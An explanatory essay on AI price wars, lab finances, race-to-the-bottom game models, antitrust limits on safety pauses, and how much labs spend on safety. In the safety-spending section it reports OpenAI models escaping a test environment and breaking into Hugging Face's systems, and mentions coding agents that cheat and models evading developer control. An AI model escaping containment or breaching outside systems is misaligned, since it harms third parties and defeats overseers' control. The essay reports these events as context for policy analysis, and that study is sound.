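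Anthropic's profits will also become harder to compare from one period to the next. It used to buy computing mostly as a service and record the cost as the capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, including under $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and spreads the cost over several years. Reported profit could therefore change even if prices, sales and the number of computers stayed the same.

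### Which kind of underpricing do the accounts show?

The labs' accounts record only what customers paid, so they can't show whether prices are below what AI is worth to users. The evidence that prices are that low comes from surveys and studies of firms.

A margin of 85 percent weakens the case that Anthropic charges less than the most profitable price. The estimated margin of 40 percent in 2025 looked too low by the Lerner rule, but a margin of 85 percent maximizes profit at an elasticity of about 1.2, close to several of the OpenRouter estimates. Anthropic may still have been charging too little in the third quarter, when it was renting extra computers at high prices. If it needed them to serve customers, each additional token cost much more to produce than the average one, and raising prices might have been more profitable than adding capacity.

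Anthropic's prices are well above its serving cost and close to its full cost. Its operating loss over the nine months was $1.3 billion, which prices 4 percent higher would have covered if customers had bought the same amount. This loss probably understates how well its prices cover its costs, because a growing lab pays now for models that it will sell later in much larger volume. Most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released since the spring. If serving costs stayed at 15 percent of revenue, the quarter left $14.4 billion after serving costs, more than the $9.7 billion that Kahn reports for research in the first half of the year.

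Only OpenAI's results clearly show prices below full cost. Its third-quarter revenue covered 48 percent of its adjusted costs. Some of those costs are investments in future models, but revenue would have to more than double, with no increase in spending, for OpenAI to break even.

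## Does price competition push labs to take more risks?

OpenAI spent more than twice what it earned in the third quarter of 2026, while cutting prices. A company in that position has good reason to release its next model quickly, and perhaps to test it less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make AI's risks worse.

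But the hope of large profits also draws companies and investors to AI, so low prices might slow the race.

### What does a month of extra testing cost?

Suppose a lab has monthly revenue of $100 million, serving costs of $20 million and fixed costs of $60 million for computers and staff. It could release a new model now or test it for another month. If it waits, a quarter of its customers will use a rival's newer model that month.

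| | Profit if it releases now | Profit if it waits | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prices | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Prices 20 percent lower | $0 | −$15 million | $15 million |

At the lower prices, a lab gains less from rushing, because each customer it would lose by waiting brings in less profit. But the lab now loses money if it waits, and a lab that is short of cash may not be able to afford that.

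The danger that price competition will push a lab to take more risks depends on how much money the lab has. Anthropic has enough cash to easily afford a month's delay. OpenAI would find a delay harder to afford because it depends on investors, who may hesitate to fund a company whose growth is slowing.

A price war can also get customers used to switching. If a third of them leave during the delay instead of a quarter, waiting costs $20 million even at the lower prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives extra testing before release as an example of how a careful lab can lose market share to less careful ones.

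### Do buyers pay for safety?

A lab could recover the cost of testing if customers paid more for a safer model. Customers can compare prices and try a model on their own work, but they can't easily tell whether it would help a stranger plan an attack, or whether it would evade its developer's control in some rare situation. Many possible victims aren't customers. Fake intimate images made with AI, for instance, harm the person shown in them.

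Businesses have reason to care about ordinary mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. In Tsoy's mathematical model, one AI provider sells to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so the firms spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit.

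The provider may spend too little on safety training. Suppose $10 million of training would save each of five travel agencies $3 million, or $15 million in total. If the provider can recover only half of that saving, $7.5 million, through higher fees, it has no commercial reason to do the training. Tsoy's model covers errors that more training data can reduce. It leaves out catastrophic risks, which buyers have even less reason to pay to reduce.

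There is little direct evidence of what businesses pay for reliability and security. Many developers pay extra for closed models, but Nagle and Yue could not tell whether the reason was reliability, privacy or habit. Since then, many customers have moved toward cheaper models. OpenRouter studied about 120,000 companies that use Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's share of their spending on the two labs fell from three quarters early in 2026 to about half in September, according to 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* story. The head of one startup said it was moving to OpenAI because of cost and because it did not want to depend on a single lab.

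Some Claude users also disliked the safety limits that Anthropic placed on Fable 5. Customers can easily notice a refusal but not a disaster it prevented, so safeguards can lose sales even when they work. These data mostly describe AI startups and technology companies, though, and a bank or hospital might be willing to pay much more for security.

### A mathematical race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

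A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, which Armstrong and his colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting someone else win. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has raised the risk of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

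s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this formula gives a number above 1, teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Number of teams | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter. With two teams and e = 1, each has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance that its AI is safe, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would expect 0.5. But if only one did, it would win one time in eight and expect 0.125.

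The result also depends on how much a team gains by skipping precautions. If μ is 2, skill matters more, and two teams choose complete safety even when e is 1. Knowing more about rivals increases the risk in this model. If both teams know each other's capabilities and μ and e are both 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

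### Would a smaller prize make the race safer?

The Armstrong model has no prices, but its payoffs can stand for profits. Then e is the share of the winner's profit that a losing lab misses out on. If the winner earns $100 billion and a loser earns $50 billion, e is 0.5. Halving both profits leaves e unchanged, so labs in the model take the same risks even though the prize is smaller.

In this model, price competition affects how much risk labs take only if it changes the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing, relative to what the winner earns. The next table gives three possibilities, each with three labs and μ = 1.

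| Market | Winner's profit | Each loser's profit | e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and losers do well | $100 billion | $50 billion | 0.5 | 33% |
| Only the best model makes money | $40 billion | $0 | 1 | 67% |
| Cheap rivals limit the winner's price | $60 billion | $50 billion | 0.17 | 0% |

The outcome in the middle row is possible. If labs with equally good models earn almost nothing above their serving costs, a lab needs a lead to make much profit. Price competition can therefore lower profits across the industry while strengthening each lab's incentive to get ahead.

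Labs could reduce e by promising to share their winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the Armstrong model to study such a promise.

The size of the prize also affects how many labs enter. Suppose e and μ are 1 and joining the race costs $3.5 billion. If n labs enter, each wins with probability 1/n and its AI is then safe with probability 1/n, so its expected winnings are the prize divided by n². A prize of $100 billion attracts five labs, each expecting to win $4 billion on average. A prize of $50 billion attracts only three, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 67 percent. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already paid to enter, so low prices are more likely to keep newcomers out than to make these three leave.

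*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies how a commercial prize affects the speed of AI development. In Gan's model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A catastrophe at one lab ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, every lab has some value, and one also wins the prize. A lab that finishes sooner is more likely to win the prize.

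| Prize as a share of the industry's value | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

Gan took the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the contest so that three labs would spend half their computing on capability research, so these percentages are not forecasts. The exercise supports only the direction of the effect, which is that labs go faster when more of the industry's value goes to the leader. As in the Armstrong model, halving all the profits would not change the labs' behavior.

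### Today's sales or a later dominant position?

Gan leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes both this income and a prize at the end. In each round, two teams share the market in proportion to their speed. A team that ignores safety moves faster but earns nothing that round if customers find out.

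Suppose the market is worth $120 million a round and ignoring safety doubles a team's speed. Two careful teams earn $60 million each. If one becomes careless, it gets two thirds of the market, or $80 million, but nothing if it is caught. When the chance of being caught is above 25 percent, the careless team earns less on average than a careful one would.

If there is also a $2 billion prize for the first team to complete ten steps of work, two careful teams finish together after ten rounds and split it. This adds $100 million a round to each team's income, bringing it to $160 million a round. A careless team finishes in five rounds and takes the whole prize, worth $400 million a round. It earns more than a careful team even if customers catch its carelessness every time and it never makes a sale, as long as the carelessness doesn't ruin the project.

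Customers can discipline a lab that depends on today's sales, but they have much less influence over one that expects a dominant position later. The labs' behavior fits the second description better. OpenAI is spending far more than it earns. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has boasted of a $30 trillion "total addressable market", meaning all the sales it could compete for. That is more than 400 times its annualized revenue in the third quarter. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

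Such a dominant position may not exist. Some economists think AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several, because models are expensive to train and cheap to run, and a company with more users collects more training data. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. Anthropic lost a third of its share of OpenRouter companies' spending within nine months, which is some evidence for their view. But labs act on what they expect, so the hope of dominance can speed up a race even if no lab ever becomes dominant.

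If labs are racing mainly to secure a strong position later, today's price cuts affect how much they rush only indirectly, by changing the profits they expect and the money they can raise. Price competition would then be a weaker cause of risk-taking than the usual argument suggests.

### Could labs slow down without an agreement?

In the models so far, each lab makes one choice and never responds to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two labs that earn profits over time and can change their development speed at any point. A lab can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. If the leading lab gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both labs' profits becomes possible.

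The outcome depends on the rate of disaster, on α, which is how fast a lab's profit grows with its own progress, and on β, which is how fast its rival's progress reduces that profit. In the simplest version, where the rate of disaster is the same however far ahead the leader is:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), labs that start level with safety knowledge can't keep holding back.
- Between (1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α, labs may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
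- Above (1 − g) × α, holding back is stable and racing is not.

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If fiercer competition passes most of the benefit of better models to customers, raising β to 1.8, the lower limit drops to 0.1 because labs that race together gain little. Mutual restraint becomes possible at a much lower risk, but the upper limit stays at 1, so a lab that expects its rival to race may still race too. If competition instead reduces the profit from a lab's own progress, with α at 1.2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.1 and 0.6, and the level of risk at which racing stops being stable also falls. Low prices could therefore discourage racing, provided they don't increase the reward for being ahead.

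In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain if labs can hide new models, because a lab can build a lead before its rival notices. In the Armstrong result, by contrast, more information increases the risk. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's labs can respond to what they learn by speeding up, and the threat of this deters cheating.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a catastrophe would hurt a lab whether the lab or its rival caused it, so the danger does not affect the lab's choice between going first and going second. Labs therefore race no matter how large the catastrophe might be. This reasoning is convincing when a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, but much less so when the leader could lower the risk by waiting.

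*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money immediately, but added to a personal risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The study attributes unsafe choices partly to early habits, the other player's behavior and the fear of falling behind. Because every group faced the same competition, the results can't show whether lower prices would make people more careless.

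### What happened in 2026?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Price competition is a poor explanation, because OpenAI didn't start the price war until the summer. Anthropic was then taking three quarters of the money that companies using OpenRouter spent on the two labs, and in the spring demand for Claude Code was so high that the service often failed. Fear of falling behind in capability fits the timing better.

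Anthropic takes a similar position in its prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, the company will admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's, but it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Gan's model partly supports this position. If one of three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow only a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three slow down, it falls to 6 percent. One lab acting alone therefore achieves about a quarter of the possible reduction, which is still significant if the numbers are even roughly right. But the model leaves out the customers and revenue that the slower lab would lose.

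In mid-September Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. But Anthropic and OpenAI both released cheaper models on 22 September, though Nolan points out that neither was a large step forward in capability. Anthropic described the alignment testing of its model, Opus 5.5, as its most rigorous so far, and gave the model safeguards previously reserved for Fable 5.1. At least in this case, a lab cut prices and tested more at the same time.

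Price competition rewards labs for making existing abilities cheaper, which can leave fewer researchers to develop the new abilities that capability competition rewards. In practice, the two kinds of competition are hard to separate, because a lab with a better model can charge more, and a lab with cheaper models can run more AI agents on its own research.

In November, the Center for AI Safety organized a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organizers cited the February decision, and that the statement accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Higher token prices would not address this complaint, which is about capability.

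Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy the same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He accepts that a leading lab speeds up the whole field, but thinks it can also pull its rivals toward safer practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. These are the claims of an interested party, and they don't show whether Anthropic has slowed the race more than it has sped it up. The essay also proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, which would apply to Anthropic's rivals too.

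### Why can't labs just agree to charge more or slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without hearing any justification, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* A lab may therefore match a rival's price on its own, but it may not agree with that rival to keep prices high, even if both would spend the extra money on safety.

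An agreement to delay new models could count as a limit on output. The legal risk depends on its form:

| Form of pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Intermediate |
| The labs sign a pause agreement with one another | High |

The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement. A safety defense might fail even under the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding endangered the public. A lab that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires labs to stop at specified danger levels, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

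On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement. AP reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what labs may do. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could do this by announcing that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety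 Risks* (2025) also describes joint safety research as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

A limit on research need not limit sales, because labs could use the computing freed from developing new models to serve customers. People might then wait longer for better models but have more access to existing ones. Gan therefore sees a case for treating agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices. However, Gan's model doesn't include prices and can't be used to show that customers would gain.

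The companies have so far agreed only on safety checks. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside audits. They will meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings may themselves raise antitrust concerns. The accord has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, so in Gan's model the labs race as fast as before.

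## Do low prices leave less money for safety work?

Safety work is the research, testing and safeguards meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and it costs money. A higher price leads to more of this work only if it raises profit, the lab spends the extra profit on research, and some of that spending goes to safety. Even then, the extra work may not make AI systems safer.

### From a higher price to safer AI

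The table is based on the earlier estimates of how a 20 percent price rise would have changed Anthropic's profit in the first half of 2026, and on the assumption that Anthropic would have put the whole change into research and given 6 percent of it to safety. The 6 percent figure is Anthropic's estimate of safety's share of its research computing for one week in July.

| Price elasticity | Change in profit | Change in safety spending |
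|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +$1.8 billion | +$108 million |
| 1.11 | +$0.1 billion | +$6 million |
| 1.88 | −$1.7 billion | −$102 million |

A lab might also save the extra profit, or use it to pay for computers it has already ordered.

The share of an extra dollar that goes to safety can differ from the average share. If the safety team already has what it asked for, the whole dollar may go to making models more capable. But low prices would matter a great deal at a lab that pays for its next model first and gives safety whatever remains. If that lab has a budget of $100 million and the model takes $94 million, losing $6 million of profit would end its safety work, even though safety is only 6% of the budget.

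More spending on safety may not produce much useful work. Some of the money may raise the pay of researchers who already work on safety, and some may go to research the lab would have funded anyway because it helps sales. According to Fortune, businesses also care about two of Anthropic's main research topics, making models follow human intentions and understanding why they give certain answers. Safety research that no customer asks for depends more on spare money.

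### What is known about safety spending

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a safety budget in dollars, so outsiders have to estimate spending on safety from computing power, staff and publications.

The best figure on safety work comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed a set of measures in September 2026. Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week may not be typical. Anthropic warns that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the figure doesn't measure total effort, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports.

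Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If 6 percent of that went to safety, safety spending was about $580 million, a rate of about $1.2 billion a year. The estimate is rough because it applies one week's share to six months of spending.

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that monitors its riskiest work and disclosed that it adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. It also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and paused its largest planned training run. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that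 a new model had reached the company's highest category of cyber risk.

OpenAI took on these costs during the price war, between its price cuts for Luna and Sol. Low prices and large losses evidently didn't stop the lab from paying for safety once it had seen a serious failure, but they may have delayed the same precautions before then.

There is less information about safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. This is a columnist's rough estimate, and the number depends on whether it includes engineers who build safeguards into products.

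Counting publications gives yet another result. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety had risen at OpenAI and fallen clearly at Anthropic. But the method counts a product announcement the same as a year of research, so Anthropic's share may have fallen just because it published more about its products.

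### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI never kept the promise, citing half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The team got its computing power through ordinary quarterly budgets, which never came close to 20 percent, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI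 actually spent*, which summarizes a later *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent.

The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 percent each year or 5 percent a year for four years. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI gave the team 5 percent of that amount each year while its total computing power tripled annually, the team's share of the total would fall from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.2 percent in the fourth.

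OpenAI made and broke this promise when AI of a given ability cost far more than it does now, so high prices did not protect the team's computing power. According to Kahn's sources, the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share when Ilya Sutskever, its other leader, left.

### Is money the constraint?

A lack of money probably isn't what limits safety work at Anthropic. The company had $146.6 billion in cash and credit at the end of September, before its share sale. On the rough estimate above, doubling its safety computing for a year would cost about $1.2 billion, less than 1 percent of that amount.

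Investors supplied most of the labs' cash because they expect large profits, which depend on future prices. Suppose investors expect a lab to earn $50 billion a year and value it at 20 times that, or $1 trillion. The lab can raise $80 billion by selling 8 percent of its shares. If a price war convinces investors that it will earn only half as much, selling the same shares would raise $40 billion. Expected prices can therefore affect a lab's budget much more than this year's margin does.

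Low prices would affect OpenAI most, since it spends more than twice its revenue. $40 billion would cover more than 30 years of safety spending at Anthropic's level. Lower expected prices might well force a lab to spend less, but its managers would still choose whether to cut safety work or capability research.

Investors have limited power over that choice at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't easily force Anthropic to cut or raise safety spending. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body, and that the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety.

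Computing power is harder for labs to get than money, because it is in short supply and new data centers take time to build. Raising prices would free some of it, since customers would use less. Suppose a lab uses 40 units of computing power to serve customers and 60 for research, with 6 percent of the research units going to safety. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.11, a 20 percent price rise frees about 7 units. If the lab moves them all to research and still gives safety 6 percent, safety rises from 3.6 units to about 4. The lab could get the same increase without changing its prices by moving less than 1 percent of its research computing from capability to safety.

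Skilled people may be the scarcest resource. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on a machine-compiled wiki, calls them the core constraint and estimates that 2,000 to 3,500 people worldwide work full-time on AI safety research. The estimate is rough, but training a researcher takes longer than transferring money.

Money can still buy some safety work quickly, such as human review. Anthropic's systems mark about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week for further checks, and people review only about 50 of the most urgent, according to IT之家. If a review took half an hour and cost $50, having people check every marked record would cost $260 million a year and require about 1,250 full-time reviewers. Most of the records are probably harmless, so this might be a poor use of the money, but Anthropic could afford it at its current prices.

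AI may also make the shortage of people matter less. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. If agents can do safety research too, labs will be able to turn money into safety work more easily, and into capability research as well.

### An illustration with $1 billion

Suppose a lab spends $1.2 billion a year on safety and $18.2 billion on capability research, roughly what Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 imply for a full year. Higher prices then bring in an extra $1 billion a year, which the lab splits between the two.

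| Share for safety | Extra safety spending | Extra capability spending | Rise in safety spending | Rise in capability spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $990 million | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 5% | $50 million | $950 million | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| 20% | $200 million | $800 million | 17% | 4.4% |

If the lab spends on safety only 1 or 5 percent of the extra revenue from a higher price, safety becomes a smaller part of its work. Safety becomes a larger part only at 20 percent, and even then capability research gets four dollars of that revenue for each dollar spent on safety.

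Suppose capability research increases risk and safety work reduces it. If a lab spends 20 percent of the extra money on safety and the rest on capability research, the money reduces risk overall only if a dollar of safety work reduces risk by more than four times as much as a dollar of capability research increases it. At 5 percent the ratio must exceed 19, and at 1 percent it must exceed 99. Such ratios are possible, since a cheap safeguard might prevent a disaster, while another $800 million might barely speed up a lab that already spends $18 billion.

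The amounts are also small next to the labs' plans. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and an extra $1 billion is less than 0.2 percent of that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If safety kept a constant share of that spending, its computing budget would also quadruple each year, a much larger increase than any plausible price rise could fund.

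### Money from outside the labs

Much safety research takes place outside the AI companies. Taxes fund government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, so token prices hardly affect their budgets.

Private donors depend more on the AI industry. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given about $336 million to AI safety through the funder Coefficient Giving, according to the wiki EA Crux Project. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given more than $150 million to AI safety, according to the same wiki. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round, which valued the company at $550 million before the investment.

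Gifts of lab shares could soon exceed these sums, since Anthropic recorded a $2 billion charge in a single quarter for matching its employees' donations. No one has published a figure for how much of these gifts will go to safety.

The value of these gifts depends on the profits investors expect. If $2 billion of shares lose 30 percent of their value because investors expect a long price war, the charities receive $600 million less. Charities have no other business to make up the loss, so low prices might reduce safety work outside the labs more than inside them. Gifts of shares also create a conflict of interest, since an organization that tests Anthropic's models shouldn't depend on Anthropic's share price. The organization can reduce this conflict by selling the shares immediately.

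### Cheap access for independent researchers

Researchers outside the labs are also customers, and low prices let them run more experiments. A research group that wants to know how often a coding agent cheats might run 1,000 sessions of the size priced earlier. Those sessions would have cost $28,000 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and cost $10,400 with Fable 5.2. A $30,000 grant now pays for almost three such experiments instead of one.

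People who want to misuse AI get the same discount. Cheap tokens also don't give researchers everything they need, because some of the most important questions are about unreleased models or what happens inside a model when it answers. A lab could raise its prices and give safety researchers free credits, but then it would be choosing who studies its products.

### Levies, spending rules and grants

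Raising prices is an expensive way to fund safety work, because most of the extra money goes elsewhere. The table compares ways of adding about $1 billion a year to safety work, using Anthropic's estimated research spending and the third-quarter revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. It assumes the levy doesn't reduce sales.

| Method | What it takes | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices, with 5% of the extra profit going to safety | $20 billion of extra profit | Customers |
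| A levy on the two labs' revenue, spent only on safety | A rate of about 0.9% | Customers and labs |
| A required safety share | 5 more percentage points of Anthropic's research spending | Investors, and customers who wait longer for better models |
| Public grants | $1 billion of government spending | Taxpayers |

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, includes options for taxing AI revenue and tokens, and lists AI companies and their business customers as the payers. A tax on profits would currently raise little because, according to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax.

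How a levy is split between labs and customers depends on competition. In the earlier example of a lone seller, a levy of 10 on each unit raises the seller's most profitable price from 60 to 65, so buyers and the seller each pay half. If many sellers compete, the price rises from 20 to 30 and buyers pay the whole levy.

A tax per token would affect cheap models most. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens would double GPT-6 Luna's input price but raise Claude Fable 5.2's by about 1 percent. Free chatbots would be affected most of all, although frontier models probably create more of the danger. A tax on revenue would avoid this problem.

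A levy helps only if the government spends the money on safety, and recent American proposals would spend it on other things. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would fund housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Senator Mark Kelly wants to use taxes on technology companies to address job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed public wealth fund would pay for dividends, housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

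Requiring labs to devote a set share of their resources to safety would affect their priorities directly. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that labs commit a quarter of their computing to safety before their models score 205 on Epoch AI's index of ability. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. The threshold is based on the assumption that danger doubles with every 5 points. ptd estimates that the worst AI attack so far did $3 billion to $6 billion of damage, with models at about Astra's level. At that rate, the 36-point rise to 205 would multiply the damage by almost 150, to between $440 billion and $880 billion, a range that includes the $700 billion cost of the Chernobyl disaster. Nobody knows whether danger grows this way, and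 ptd calls the assumption heavily simplified.

Raising safety's share of Anthropic's research spending from 6 to 25 percent would add about $3.7 billion a year to safety work. If the share stayed at 6 percent, the same increase would require more than $60 billion of extra profit, almost as much as Anthropic's annualized revenue.

Such a rule needs a definition of safety work and a way to check it. Anthropic considers computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a possible system in which labs would log each computing job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Sorting jobs is difficult because much research makes a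 model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen count all such work as capability research, because labs could otherwise relabel it to meet a target.

They think good auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if labs try to cheat. If they mean 6 percent of all computing, the error could be larger than the 4 percent that a lab today uses, in their example, for research without capability gains. Auditors could therefore enforce a 20 percent cap on capability research much more reliably than a small minimum for safety.

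A California bill from December 2026 would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can use for AI that improves itself, and would require independent checks of their monthly safety reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*. IFP, an American think tank, proposes encouraging labs to move resources to safety work or to wider use of existing AI, but only after automated AI research crosses a defined danger threshold.

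In Dean and Larsen's example, a cap reduces capability research from 66 to 20 percent of a lab's computing and raises the share that serves customers from about 20 to 50 percent, so labs would probably charge less for existing models. The labs' investors would bear much of the cost, because each lab would have less chance of pulling ahead of the others.

Public grants for safety research wouldn't change prices or the labs' budgets, and researchers who receive them don't depend on the companies they study for funding. But a grant can't buy access to an unreleased model. Researchers need the lab's permission or a law that requires the lab to give them access.
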